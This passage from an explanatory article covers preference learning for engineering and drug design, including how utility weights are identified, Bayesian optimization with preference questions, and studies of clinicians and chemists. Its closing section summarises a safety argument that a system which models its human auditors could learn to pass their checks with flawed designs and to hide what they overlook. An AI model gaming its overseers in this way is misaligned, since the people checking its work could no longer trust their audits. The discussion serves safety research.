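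The ranking converges, but the fitted utility functions may not, because a system could double their scale after every answer and still rank every design correctly. Chambers and colleagues show that for any utility function representing the designer's preferences, some sequence of utility functions fitted to the data converges to it.

Basu and Echenique study the separate question of how fast a system can learn. They use the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension* of a theory of choice, which is the largest number of comparisons that the theory could fit whatever the answers. A theory with a low dimension is easy to refute because even a few answers may contradict it. For a given accuracy, the number of answers needed to learn somebody's preferences grows in proportion to the dimension.

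For expected utility, the dimension grows in step with the number of states of the world. With ten states, the theory cannot fit every possible set of answers to 11 comparisons. For the Choquet integral, the dimension grows exponentially, and the minimum number of observations needed for reliable prediction exceeds 250 for ten states and 180,000 for twenty. These results carry over to designs if objectives stand in for states, because expected utility weights payoffs by probabilities that sum to one, just as a weighted sum weights scores. An engineer with ten objectives and a full Choquet utility would have to answer hundreds of questions before a system could predict her choices reliably.

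Basu and Echenique also consider people who judge each option by its worst case. A designer with several customers might have a set of weights for each customer and rate every arm by its lowest utility across customers. With three or more states (here, objectives), this theory has an infinite dimension unless something limits the possible sets of weights. In that case, no number of answers guarantees accurate predictions for every such designer.

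This is consistent with the result of Chambers and colleagues. A worst-case designer always prefers an arm that is better on every objective, so estimates of her ranking converge. But convergence can be as slow as the worst designer and the worst selection of questions allow, and the system cannot determine in advance how many answers will be enough.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide here. Basu and Echenique note that some one-parameter models have infinite dimension. For instance, if utility were a sine wave of unknown frequency in a single score, then for a suitable list of comparisons with a design that scores 0, every possible set of answers would fit some frequency.

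### Objectives that the designs do not separate

So far, the designer has been able to compare every combination of scores. An ordinary product line offers far fewer. Suppose that every arm she sees uses the same alloy in different thicknesses, so that strength and durability always have equal scores. Her utility is then

$$u = 0.4\,y_1 + 0.3\,y_2 + (0.2 + 0.1)\,y_3,$$

and her choices can reveal that strength and durability together have a weight of 0.3 but not how it divides between them. A designer who cares only about strength and one who cares only about durability would make the same choices forever. They would part company over a new alloy that gives one arm scores of 0.9 for strength and 0.3 for durability and another arm the reverse.

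This can happen even when the objectives don't move in lockstep. Suppose that the four scores of every arm on offer add up to 2. Adding 0.1 to each weight then raises the utility of every arm by 0.2, so no choice changes. After rescaling, the true weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 fit her answers no better than 0.36, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.14. Her cost weight could be anything above 0.25 and up to 0.5. None of these arms beats another on everything, so they could all lie on one Pareto front. Choices from a flat front like this can't fully determine the weights, however many she makes.

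*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual condition for identifying a weighted sum, which is that the differences between the options shown span every direction. This condition fails if every option has equal strength and durability scores, if the scores always add up to the same total, or if one objective never varies. If all the arms were equally durable, her choices would reveal the ratios among the other three weights, which are 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22 after rescaling, but nothing about the weight on durability.

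An objective that nobody measured can also mislead the system. The designer may like arms that are easy to inspect, and the cheap ones may be easy to inspect because their shapes are simple. The system then attributes her preference for these arms to their low cost and overestimates how much she cares about money. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists in one branch of the field routinely assume that people see things the analyst does not. In their models, these unseen factors make choices appear random. That works if the unseen factors are unrelated to the measured scores, but in this example the simple shape is related to cost.

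Designs that she never sees cause a related problem. Chambers and colleagues point out that if an experimenter leaves out a whole region of options, preferences within it are very hard to gauge. A weighted sum lets the system extrapolate from the options it has shown, but its predictions in the omitted region then depend on the formula holding there.

Drago and colleagues ask whether comparisons could also reveal the objectives themselves. In their model, an expert compares two options and may call them incomparable, which is more likely the more their advantages conflict. The system knows the features of each option but not how the expert combines them into objectives. With two objectives, unlimited answers identify both, except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well, because the answers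 depend only on the total advantage and its spread across objectives. For example, gains of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 on three objectives have the same total and spread as gains of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. Unlimited answers identify the total utility in every case.

### Gaps, errors and attention

With logistic errors, a designer's answers depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in utility. A designer who chooses E over A nine times in ten may have a stronger preference than one who chooses it six times in ten, or she may be more careful. For one person, a convention such as weights that sum to 1 fixes the scale of utility, and the system can then estimate $\beta$ from her answers. The convention does not help the system work out which of two people would mind more about losing the argument.

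The ambiguity is greater when some designs are harder to judge than others. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each option an average utility $r$ and a spread $s$, and the chance of choosing option 1 over option 2 is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. Multiplying every $r$ and every $s$ by the same factor changes nothing, so comparisons alone can't separate large utilities with large errors from small utilities with small ones.

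If errors depend on the pair, comparisons reveal much less. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, supposes that people have limited attention and notice some differences more readily than others. The log odds of a choice (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in utility after full reflection, $\beta$ is the attention that the pair receives, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first option. A 50-50 split may mean that two arms are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see.

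Xing constructs an example with three options, here arms X, Y and Z, whose true utilities are 2, 1 and 0.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Better arm chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| X or Z | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Y or Z | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair, but the ordinary logistic model, fitted to unlimited answers of this kind, still ranks Y above X. Y beats Z easily while X barely beats Z, and X's narrow win over Y is too small to offset that difference in the fit.

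Xing proves that for any set of utilities and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. If there are no defaults, any utilities that agree with the majority choice on each pair will fit, given suitable levels of attention. The choices therefore don't determine the size of any difference in utility, and a better model would not solve this problem.

The system can at least detect that the logistic model is wrong. Under that model, the log odds of X over Y and of Y over Z must add up to the log odds of X over Z. In the example, the first two are 0.4 and 2.0, so the third should be 2.4, but it is only 0.4. Xing applied this test to 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. The share of the data that no single scale of quality could explain was 4.2%, compared with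 an average of 2.5% from chance alone. If the logistic model were right, a share this large would occur less than 1% of the time. But the misfit was tiny, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and became weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side. It also doesn't prove that attention is the cause, because the votes came from many people asking about many things, and mixing people can produce the same pattern.

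### Several people in one record

Teams often share a design tool, and a record of their choices may not show who made each one. Suppose the engineers on two shifts compare the same three arms, one light, one balanced and one tough.

| Shift | Half the engineers rank them | The other half rank them |
|---|---|---|
| Day | light, balanced, tough | tough, balanced, light |
| Night | balanced, light, tough | tough, light, balanced |

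On both shifts, the answers split 50-50 on every pair of arms. If the answers are anonymous, no number of comparisons can distinguish the day shift from the night shift, or either shift from a single engineer who is indifferent and chooses at random. But the balanced arm is a good compromise for the day shift and the last choice of half the night shift.

Pareto picks, in which each engineer chooses one arm from all three, distinguish the two shifts because nobody on the day shift picks the balanced arm and half the night shift does. A pick among three options therefore gives information about a group that no number of answers about pairs can provide.

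Assuming that utility is a weighted sum of the objectives helps too. With two objectives and no errors, if two designs tie when the weight on the first objective is $w = 0.3$, the share of answers favoring the design with the higher first score is the share of people whose weight is above 0.3. Pairs that tie at other weights give the rest of the distribution. A system that instead fits a single set of weights to all the answers will find intermediate weights that may not match anyone's. Fang and colleagues point out that the standard logistic model can express disagreement between people only by shrinking the difference between the options, so strong but opposed preferences look like mild indifference.

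Even the correct distribution of weights does not show whether weights differ between people or change within one person. If choices are recorded without names, a designer whose cost weight varies evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 from day to day produces the same data as a large team of engineers whose fixed weights are spread evenly over that range. Recording names would distinguish the two cases, because an engineer with a fixed weight gives the same answer when asked the same question again.

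### Goals and mistakes

All these results suppose that the designer is trying, with some success, to choose what she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, drop that assumption. They treat a person's behavior as the product of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the actions. The suspension-arm designer's picks have at least three explanations:

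- She has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and picks the best arm by them.
- She has the opposite weights, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and always picks the worst arm by them.
- She doesn't care about arms at all and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce these picks.

Each explanation predicts everything she would do in any situation, so watching her for longer cannot show which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, does not help, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. A system that acted on the opposite weights would recommend expensive, heavy and fragile arms. Somebody has to supply an assumption about how her choices relate to her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation cannot provide them.

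In engineering, the problem itself supplies part of that assumption. Everyone involved agrees that a cheaper, lighter and stronger arm is better, so the system can require non-negative weights, which rules out the same weights with their signs reversed. The monotonicity that Chambers and colleagues need to recover a ranking serves the same purpose.

Some subtler mistakes can't be identified from choices alone. Suppose the software shows durability on a second page that the designer never opens. Her picks would be the same whether she overlooked the page or didn't care about durability, so they don't show whether a helpful system should remind her of the page or leave her alone.

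Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the assumption that people's choices follow a known model and classify what each kind of data leaves open. For each kind, they work out which changes to a reward function would leave the data exactly as they were. They study rewards that build up over a sequence of actions, so some of the ambiguity concerns how the total divides among the steps. For a single choice among finished designs, the same reasoning gives a shorter list:

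| Kind of answer | What it leaves open about utility |
|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons of designs | Any increasing transformation |
| Comparisons with logistic errors and a known $\beta$ | An added constant |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles | An added constant and a positive scale factor |

### Why good decisions need less

Skalse and colleagues also ask which of these changes would affect the decision the reward function is meant to inform. Choosing the best arm from a list requires only the designer's ranking, so any increasing transformation of her utility function leaves the best choice unchanged. Choosing a casting process with uncertain results also requires the strength of her preferences, but not the scale or zero point of her utility function. A system can therefore make either recommendation without finding her one true utility function, if she has one.

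The same goes for weights that the designs do not separate. As long as strength and durability rise and fall together, knowing their combined weight of 0.3 is enough to recommend the correct arm every time. In the model of Drago and colleagues, the objectives may remain unknown, but every explanation that fits the answers gives the same option the highest total utility.

Modest assumptions also help a great deal in predicting choices under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market, where taxes on new cars had always been high and had hardly varied. The researchers could not tell from the data alone how people would respond to a lower tax. By assuming a model of how people choose cars, they could estimate preferences and simulate the change. They predicted that Denmark could raise revenue, cut pollution and leave most citizens better off by taxing new cars less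 and fuel more. This prediction depends on the model, which the data could not fully test.

Where assumptions are too risky, a small amount of another kind of data can determine what more choices would not. Fang and colleagues propose two extra labels for each option, showing whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and the designer calls an option acceptable 84% of the time and excellent 16% of the time. Under the bell curve assumption, its average utility is one standard deviation above the low bar and one below the high bar, so the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Knowing both removes the ambiguity between large utilities and large errors. However, the bars have to mean the same thing each time, and Fang and colleagues took their labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges.

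Response times can also help reveal how strong a preference is. Xing analyzed 31,854 judgments by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single answer carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The task tested eyesight instead of preferences, and people may answer slowly because they are tired. Kaufmann and colleagues use response times only to compare answers given under similar conditions, such as by the same person. With simulated people, their method needed only 61% to 83% as much data as the standard one to predict choices and learn the strength of preferences equally well.

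The simplest way to handle objectives that move together is to ask the designer for one choice in which they differ. The system can show her an arm with a strength of 0.9 and a durability of 0.3 next to one with the scores reversed and everything else equal. Her choice shows which objective counts more for her. The arms need not exist, but she must believe they could.

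## Finding a good design with few answers

Once an engineer has found the right suspension arm, she doesn't need precise weights. A question about strength and durability is worth her time only if the answer could change which arm the system recommends. If she makes no mistakes, the system can find E among the five arms on the front in four comparisons, by starting with A and comparing each of the other arms with the winner so far. Learning her weights to within about 0.03 took 15 answers. The system finds E without learning whether she prefers B to C.

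Choosing among five finished arms is an easy case, though. Usually nobody knows yet which arms are possible, and testing each new one takes a long simulation or a prototype. The system then has to learn both what scores a design will get and how much the designer will like them. It can be wrong about both for most designs, as long as it ranks the best attainable ones correctly. She would love an arm that costs $20 and scores 1 on everything else, but nobody can build one, so asking her about it is mostly a waste.

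### Two models and a loop

Lin and colleagues designed a procedure for this situation called Bayesian optimization with preference exploration. Bayesian optimization is a search method for problems in which every trial is expensive. A statistical model predicts the results of untried designs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the system uses these predictions to choose the next trial. Let $x$ be a design's settings, such as thickness and alloy, $f(x)$ its outcome vector and $g$ the designer's utility function. The goal is to find the $x$ with the highest $g(f(x))$. The system learns about $f$ from trials, but it can learn about $g$ only from the designer's answers.

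The procedure has five steps.

1. Engineers test a first batch of designs, spread over the whole range of settings.
2. The system fits a model of $f$ to the results. The model is a *Gaussian process*, which gives every untested design a predicted score on each objective and a margin of error. The margin is narrow close to tested designs and wide far from them.
3. The system shows the designer two outcome vectors, and she says which she prefers. The vectors may be predictions for designs that nobody has tested, so she doesn't have to wait for new results between questions.
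4. After each answer, the system updates a second Gaussian process, which models $g$, again with a margin of error, and allows for more mistakes near ties.
5. When the session ends, the system uses both models to choose the next batch of designs to test, and returns to step 2.

After the last batch, the designer looks at the results of all the tested designs and chooses one.

The model of $g$ doesn't assume a weighted sum, or even that higher scores are better. Under a weighted sum, every answer narrows the range of possible weights and so helps rank all designs. In the more flexible model, an answer about one kind of design reveals little about very different ones, so it matters more which designs the system asks about.

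Step 5 considers both a design's predicted utility and its uncertainty. Suppose the best arm so far has a utility of 0.62, and two candidates are untested. The first has a predicted utility of 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the second 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second has a lower predicted utility but a much better chance of being a real improvement. If it disappoints, the designer keeps the old arm and has only used up one test. The expected gain over 0.62 is therefore about 0.012 for the second candidate and 0.0008 for the first, so the system tests the second.

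### The better of two options

To choose the questions in step 3, Lin and colleagues start from what an answer is worth. If the system had to recommend a design now, it would recommend the one with the highest expected utility. One more answer might change that recommendation, and the worth of a question is the expected rise in the utility of the recommended design. Calculating this directly is slow, because each possible reply to each possible question requires a new search for the best design. Lin and colleagues prove that, if the designer makes no mistakes, the system can instead choose the pair that maximizes

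$$\text{EUBO}(y_1, y_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{g(y_1),\, g(y_2)\}\big],$$

the *expected utility of the best option*. This is the utility the designer could expect if she took whichever of the two designs she liked better.

The proof has two parts. First, the system can always recommend the option she chose, so the expected utility of its recommendation after her answer is at least the EUBO of the pair. Second, for any question, consider the two designs that the system would recommend after the two possible answers. The EUBO of comparing those two designs is at least the expected utility of the recommendation after the original question. Some best question therefore always compares two designs that the system might go on to recommend.

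Questions chosen for the information in the answer need not have this property. Suppose arms P and Q both have an expected utility of 0.8, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.05. Arms R and S both have an expected utility of 0.4, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.3. When two options have equal expected utilities, EUBO is that utility plus 0.4 times the standard deviation of the difference. This gives 0.82 for P and Q and 0.52 for R and S, so the system asks about P and Q. A rule based on mutual information would choose R and S, because the gap between them is probably wide enough for the designer to answer reliably. But unless her answer also gives information about P and Q, the system will recommend one of those two whatever she says.

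The rules can also disagree when the answers would give the system almost the same information. The next table gives the EUBO of the four comparisons from the earlier discussion of near-ties, for the same designer.

| Comparison | Bits with errors | EUBO |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.750 |
| (0.4, 0.9) or (0.9, 0.4) | 0.76 | 0.775 |
| (0, 1) or (0.7, 0.7) | 0.65 | 0.745 |
| (0.69, 0.71) or (0.71, 0.69) | 0.01 | 0.705 |

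Her preference flips at $w = 0.5$ in both of the first two comparisons, so an error-free answer to either would give the system the same information. Comparing the extreme designs gives more bits because she is less likely to confuse them. The second pair has a higher EUBO because she would be happier with either of its designs on average.

EUBO ignores the designer's errors, but Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how much this matters. If each utility she perceives is off by a random amount with standard deviation $\lambda$, the question that EUBO selects is worth at most about $0.43\lambda$ less than the best question would be if she made no errors. For example, before the system asks any questions, its best recommendation from the five-design front is (0.7, 0.7), with an expected utility of 0.70. An error-free answer to the second comparison would raise this to 0.775. For the designer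 in the table, $\lambda$ is about 0.06, so her answer still raises it to at least 0.749.

All this assumes that the attainable outcomes are known, but early in the search they aren't. Lin and colleagues handle this by drawing one random version of $f$ that is consistent with the test results so far. They treat the outcomes possible in that version as attainable and ask about the pair with the highest EUBO among them. They draw a new version for each question. As engineers test more designs, the versions grow more alike, and the questions concentrate on outcomes that a real design can achieve.

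### Simulated designers

Lin and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated designers. Each was a utility function the researchers chose, with 10% of its answers reversed. Some functions were weighted sums, and others imposed soft limits or fell with distance from a target design. The four main test problems included car crash safety, with three objectives, and car cab design, with nine.

Each run began with tests of 16 or 32 designs. The system then asked for three rounds of 25 comparisons and tested 8 or 16 more designs after each round, for a total of 75 answers and between 40 and 80 tests. Averaged over 30 repetitions, the versions that used EUBO found designs with higher utility than every alternative except a search that had the true utility function from the start. In a separate test of a single session, questions chosen by mutual information from the same attainable outcomes did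 almost as well as those chosen by EUBO. Choosing questions from the whole range of scores worked less well, because many involved outcomes that no design could reach.

Seventy-five answers with a 10% error rate carry at most 40 bits of information. A full Choquet utility over nine objectives has 510 free parameters, far too many for 40 bits to determine. The system still did well because it only needed to identify a good design.

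Interrupting a designer three times is disruptive, so Lin and colleagues also tried asking all 75 questions after the first batch of tests and none later. The final utilities were not significantly different, even though the system had to estimate what was attainable from only 16 or 32 test results. By contrast, a method that compared only tested designs, and modeled utility directly from a design's settings, did considerably worse when it asked all its questions after the first batch.

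### More realistic assumptions about the designer

A flexible model of utility can use up answers learning the obvious, such as that a cheaper arm is better if nothing else changes. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) builds in this knowledge by replacing the second Gaussian process with eight small neural networks. Their connection weights are all positive, so raising a score should never lower the predicted utility. This isn't strictly guaranteed, because the networks use the Swish function, whose output falls slightly as its input rises over part of the negative range. The networks start from different random values, and the spread of their predictions serves as the margin of error.

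Wang and colleagues also change the questions and the simulated designers. Their system shows only the results of designs that engineers have tested, because a designer who prefers a hypothetical arm may be disappointed to learn that she can't have it. Their simulated designers make more mistakes when two designs are almost equally good, instead of having a 10% chance of error on every question. The system starts with 10 or 20 comparisons and then asks one question for each new design it tests.

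Across six test problems, the networks got closer to the best attainable utility than the Gaussian process did. A weighted-sum model did slightly better than the networks when the simulated designer's utility was a weighted sum, and worse on the other problems. The networks still beat the Gaussian process when Wang and colleagues removed the positivity constraint, so only part of the improvement comes from assuming that more is better.

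Dubey and colleagues let a designer have several sets of weights, each representing a type of preference. Their system asks some questions to identify the active type and others to refine the weights within a type. Their most realistic test uses 10,000 simulated designs for a plant that makes PET, the plastic in drink bottles. The seven objectives are return on investment and six environmental and health measures, such as water use and toxicity. The simulated answers come from an economic type 40% of the time, an environmental type 35% and a health type 25%. After about 20 rounds, the estimated shares settled close to these values, with the smallest share slightly too low. In one reported comparison, the best design found fell short of the best attainable utility by 0.282, compared with 0.697 for a method that assumes one utility function.

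When the simulated designer had only one type, a method built for a single utility did best. Comparisons can also fail to reveal a mixture, as with the two shifts of engineers, though Dubey and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming a form for each type's utility. The system also looks for the design with the highest average utility across the types, so if the types are three people rather than three moods of one person, the winning design may be nobody's first choice.

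Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, are concerned with a designer who has to justify her choice to others. They model her preferences as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the scores that sorts designs into groups and ranks the groups. In their example, three designs score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on one objective, and the designer prefers the middle one to both others and the first to the last. The algorithm looks for the threshold that best separates winners from losers:

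- A threshold of 0.6 puts the winner below and the loser above in two of the three comparisons, and in the third both designs fall below it.
- A threshold of 0.3 separates two comparisons, but the winner is above in one and below in the other, so they cancel.

The algorithm therefore splits at 0.6 first, then at 0.3 to account for the remaining comparison. Anyone can see from the result that she likes designs that score between 0.3 and 0.6.

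A tree gives every design in a group the same utility, so EUBO would never compare two designs from the same group. Quadt and colleagues add a term that rewards questions likely to split the best group further. They use four rounds with one question per objective in each, so a designer answers 8 questions for two objectives and 20 for five. With 50 simulated designers per problem, their method was better at finding the designer's favorite design than two other methods, one readable and one not, though the designs in its final set were slightly worse on average. In a case study on car crashworthiness, the tree showed which objectives determined the preferences.

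They stop at five objectives because, according to research they cite, people cannot meaningfully compare whole designs with more than five. Lin's pilots went up to nine, and Dubey's benchmarks to eight. If the limit of five is right, a simulated designer who judges eight scores at once may be a poor guide to a real one.

### One expert and three patients

Most of this work doesn't involve people. An exception is work on *brachytherapy*, which treats cancer with a radiation source inside the body. Planners have to give the tumor a high dose while sparing the organs around it. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) start from how clinicians describe their aims. A *soft bound* is a target, such as treating more than 95% of the tumor. A *hard bound* is a limit that no plan may break, such as treating at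 least 90% of the tumor or keeping the bladder's dose below 601 centigrays.

In each round, the system shows a small set of plans and the clinician moves one bound. The system assumes she is now most interested in the plans closest to the new bound, and it updates its estimates of her bounds and weights. It also searches just outside the bounds for plans that are much better on some objective, so she can be more confident that she hasn't missed anything.

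One expert used the system to plan treatment for three past patients, with six objectives and 30 minutes per session. Chen and colleagues scored each plan relative to the one clinicians had approved for that patient, which counts as 1. The expert's plans averaged 1.11. In one case the new plan treated more of the tumor than the approved plan (96.0% versus 95.6%) and gave the bladder less radiation (436.2 versus 457.8 centigrays). The score weights all six objectives equally, so it doesn't measure how much the expert liked the plans. The study was also very small, with one expert and three cases.

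Chen and colleagues also recruited 21 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to choose magazine cover images that balanced realism against vivid color. They tested whether the search outside the bounds gave people the confidence to stop. They divided the round in which a good enough image first appeared by the total number of rounds. This ratio averaged 0.80 with the extra search and 0.62 without it, which suggests that people stopped sooner after seeing a good image. But the ratio also rises if the good image appears later, so it doesn't measure confidence alone.

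### Chemists comparing molecules

Medicinal chemists constantly make choices like these, because they have long lists of candidate molecules and can afford to make and test only a few. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) helps them choose with a loop much like that of Lin and colleagues. A chemist sees the properties of two molecules, such as toxicity, solubility and how strongly each is predicted to bind to the target protein, and says which is more promising. The system models her utility with a Gaussian process and selects more molecules for the computationally demanding binding calculation. It asks her to compare molecules drawn at random from those that currently look best, so that her answers help rank the top candidates, where the order matters.

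Dang and colleagues searched a library of 100,000 molecules for drugs that act on either of two proteins, EGFR and DRD2. After evaluating 6% of the library, the system had found up to 16 of the 37 known EGFR drugs and up to 37 of the 58 known DRD2 drugs. A random 6% would contain two or three of the EGFR drugs and three or four of the DRD2 drugs. Searching by binding strength alone also found fewer. The result shows that the chemists' trade-offs helped, but it doesn't show how accurately the system learned them. A system could also do well on this test by favoring properties typical of existing drugs, and chemists are likely to favor the same properties because they trained on those drugs.

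The best evidence on consistency comes from *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023). Over several months, 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis answered more than 5,000 questions, or about 150 each. Each question showed two molecules and asked which one the chemist would take forward in an imagined early screening campaign. According to *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (2025), which reuses the answers to test language models, the question encouraged chemists to answer quickly and intuitively.

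In two preliminary rounds, chemists saw some pairs twice. Choung and colleagues measured how consistently each chemist answered using *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It averaged 0.60 in the first round and 0.59 in the second. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.6 means that a chemist repeated her answer 80% of the time. Choung and colleagues list higher percentages for individual chemists, from 79% to 100%, averaging about 90%. Those percentages fit the kappas only if chance agreement was 75%, which is hard to reconcile with chemists choosing the left and right molecules about equally often.

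A chemist who errs at random with probability $q$ gives the same answer twice with probability $1 - 2q(1-q)$, so agreement of 80% implies an error rate of 11%, and agreement of 90% implies 5%. This range includes the 10% in Lin's pilots, so the simulations seem to have been about right on the error rate. The true rate may be higher, because agreement doesn't reveal errors that a chemist repeats, either because she remembers her first answer or because she misjudges the pair the same way both times.

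Chemists agreed with each other much less. Choung and colleagues measured agreement within the group using *Fleiss' kappa*, which works the same way, and found 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. On the same assumption about chance, two chemists who saw the same pair agreed 70% and 66% of the time. A system that learns one set of preferences for the whole group could therefore predict individual answers correctly at most 82% of the time in the first round and 78% in the second, even if it always predicted the majority's choice.

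Choung and colleagues trained a neural network on all the chemists' answers and tested it on answers it had not seen. They scored how well it separated pairs in which chemists chose the first molecule from pairs in which they chose the second, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.6 after 1,000 answers and above 0.74 after 5,000, and it was still rising.

Learning this much took far more answers than Lin's simulated designers gave, but the task was harder. The chemists compared whole molecules, and nobody told the network which few properties mattered. No standard chemical property correlated above 0.4 with the learned score. The transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues showed that a system given the objectives can predict one person's choices about as well from far fewer answers.

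### Preferences that form along the way

Each simulated designer in these tests has a fixed utility function, but a real designer may work out what she wants while answering the questions. Psychologists call such preferences *constructed* because people form them in response to the choice.

Chen and colleagues describe this happening in brachytherapy. A clinician who wants to treat more than 95% of the tumor may lower that target after finding that every such plan gives the bladder nearly its maximum dose. They connect this to research on *reference points*, the levels against which people judge gains and losses. When a clinician moves a target, she judges the plans differently and may rank them in a different order. Similarly, Quadt and colleagues note that designers who state preferences before the search begins know little about what is feasible, so those preferences can send the search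 in the wrong direction.

Judgments of molecules also seem to depend on context. In earlier studies, chemists rated molecules on a scale, and their scores had low to fair correlations. Choung and colleagues suspect *anchoring*, in which a person's rating depends on values she happens to have in mind.

Self-agreement can't be used to distinguish constructed preferences from random mistakes, because kappa counts changed answers without regard to their direction. Random mistakes should go both ways about equally. If a chemist's preferences are developing, the changes should lean one way, for example toward more soluble molecules as she sees how many strong binders do not dissolve. A system could check for this by repeating a few early questions at the end of a session. These repeats are the easiest way to test whether her utility function is fixed, though they add little information about it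 if it is.

A small change in a designer's weights can matter if it changes which design ranks first. The suspension-arm designer's weights make E the best arm. Suppose she sees several light arms during the questions and realizes how much a lighter arm would improve the car's handling. If she moves 0.1 of weight from cost to mass, D ties with E at 0.63. A system that fits one set of weights to all her answers will estimate weights between her old and new ones, and will still recommend E after she has begun to favor D.

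For the same reason, Lin's finding that one session of 75 questions works as well as three is less reassuring for real designers. The simulated designers lost little by answering early because they had nothing to learn from the later test results. An engineer who answers everything after the first batch of tests has seen only a few arms, probably none of them very good, and seeing the best arms may change her mind.

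Some newer methods allow for changes in the designer's preferences. Quadt and colleagues store designs from across the whole front so that the search can move quickly if preferences shift, and Chen and colleagues let the clinician revise her bounds in every round. Dubey and colleagues let the active type change from one answer to the next but assume that the types stay fixed. Their proposed next steps are to run tests with real decision makers and to model changing preferences.

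## What a learned design utility tells a system about people

A designer who answers a system's questions, or lets it watch her choices, usually wants it to learn as much as possible about her preferences. Some AI safety researchers worry about what a very capable system could do with that knowledge, so they care whether four weights for a suspension arm are just a setting, like the temperature on an oven, or the beginnings of a model of a person.

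### The case against human models

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, set out the worry in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Most safety research tries to get a system to learn what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant ask for more work on systems that are safe without learning it.

They separate what people would want on reflection from the ways people judge what they want, such as approving a plan because it looks good. They use "human models" to mean models of how people judge, including their mistakes.

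Their main argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose a powerful system designs a mass transit network for a new city. Engineers first test it on invented cities, and its plans look sensible and come with supporting evidence. If the system knows about transit but nothing about what people approve of, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it has learned what people approve of, the plan may look good only because it has the features that win approval.

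Suppose an inspector accepts every good design and catches nine in ten of the bad ones. If a system that knows nothing about her proposes 100 designs, 20 of them bad, she accepts 82, of which two are bad. If the system has learned which flaws she misses, and its 20 bad designs have only those flaws, she accepts all 100, including the 20 bad ones, even though her skill hasn't changed.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. They argue that the more mutual information a system's outputs share with the auditor's judgment, the less useful the audit is. Doing without human models doesn't remove the problem completely, because engineers who reject a strange design and fix the system that produced it are slowly selecting for systems that get past their checks. But this selection happens once per round of fixing, whereas training on approval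 selects at every step.

Kumar and Garrabrant also expect bugs to do more harm in a system that models people. A sign error in an objective about solving puzzles produces a system that avoids solving puzzles. The same error in an objective built on human preferences could produce a system that seeks out what people most want to avoid. If a system encodes someone's values correctly, outsiders can try to control it by threatening those values. A system that is trying to hide something can also do so more easily if it can predict what people will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space."

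They also raise two speculative worries. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and it might contain parts that pursue their own goals. They think the second risk is only slightly higher with human models than without them.

It is hard to specify a useful task precisely without a model of what people want. Even tasks that look independent of people reveal a little about where they came from. A transit system is for passengers, so its specification has to describe them somehow, and a set of abstract puzzles contains information about whoever designed them.

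### Fewer bits, less use

Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Berkeley, replied under the post that avoiding human models necessarily reduces performance. An AI system could pursue an enormous number of goals, and each bit of information about what people want halves that number. The most useful systems obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly. A system with that many bits has a very good model of people, whether or not anyone intended it to. Restricting the bits therefore limits what the system can do, and developers who accept the limit will fall behind those who don't. Shah concluded that the approach could matter only if developers coordinated closely or one of them was far ahead.

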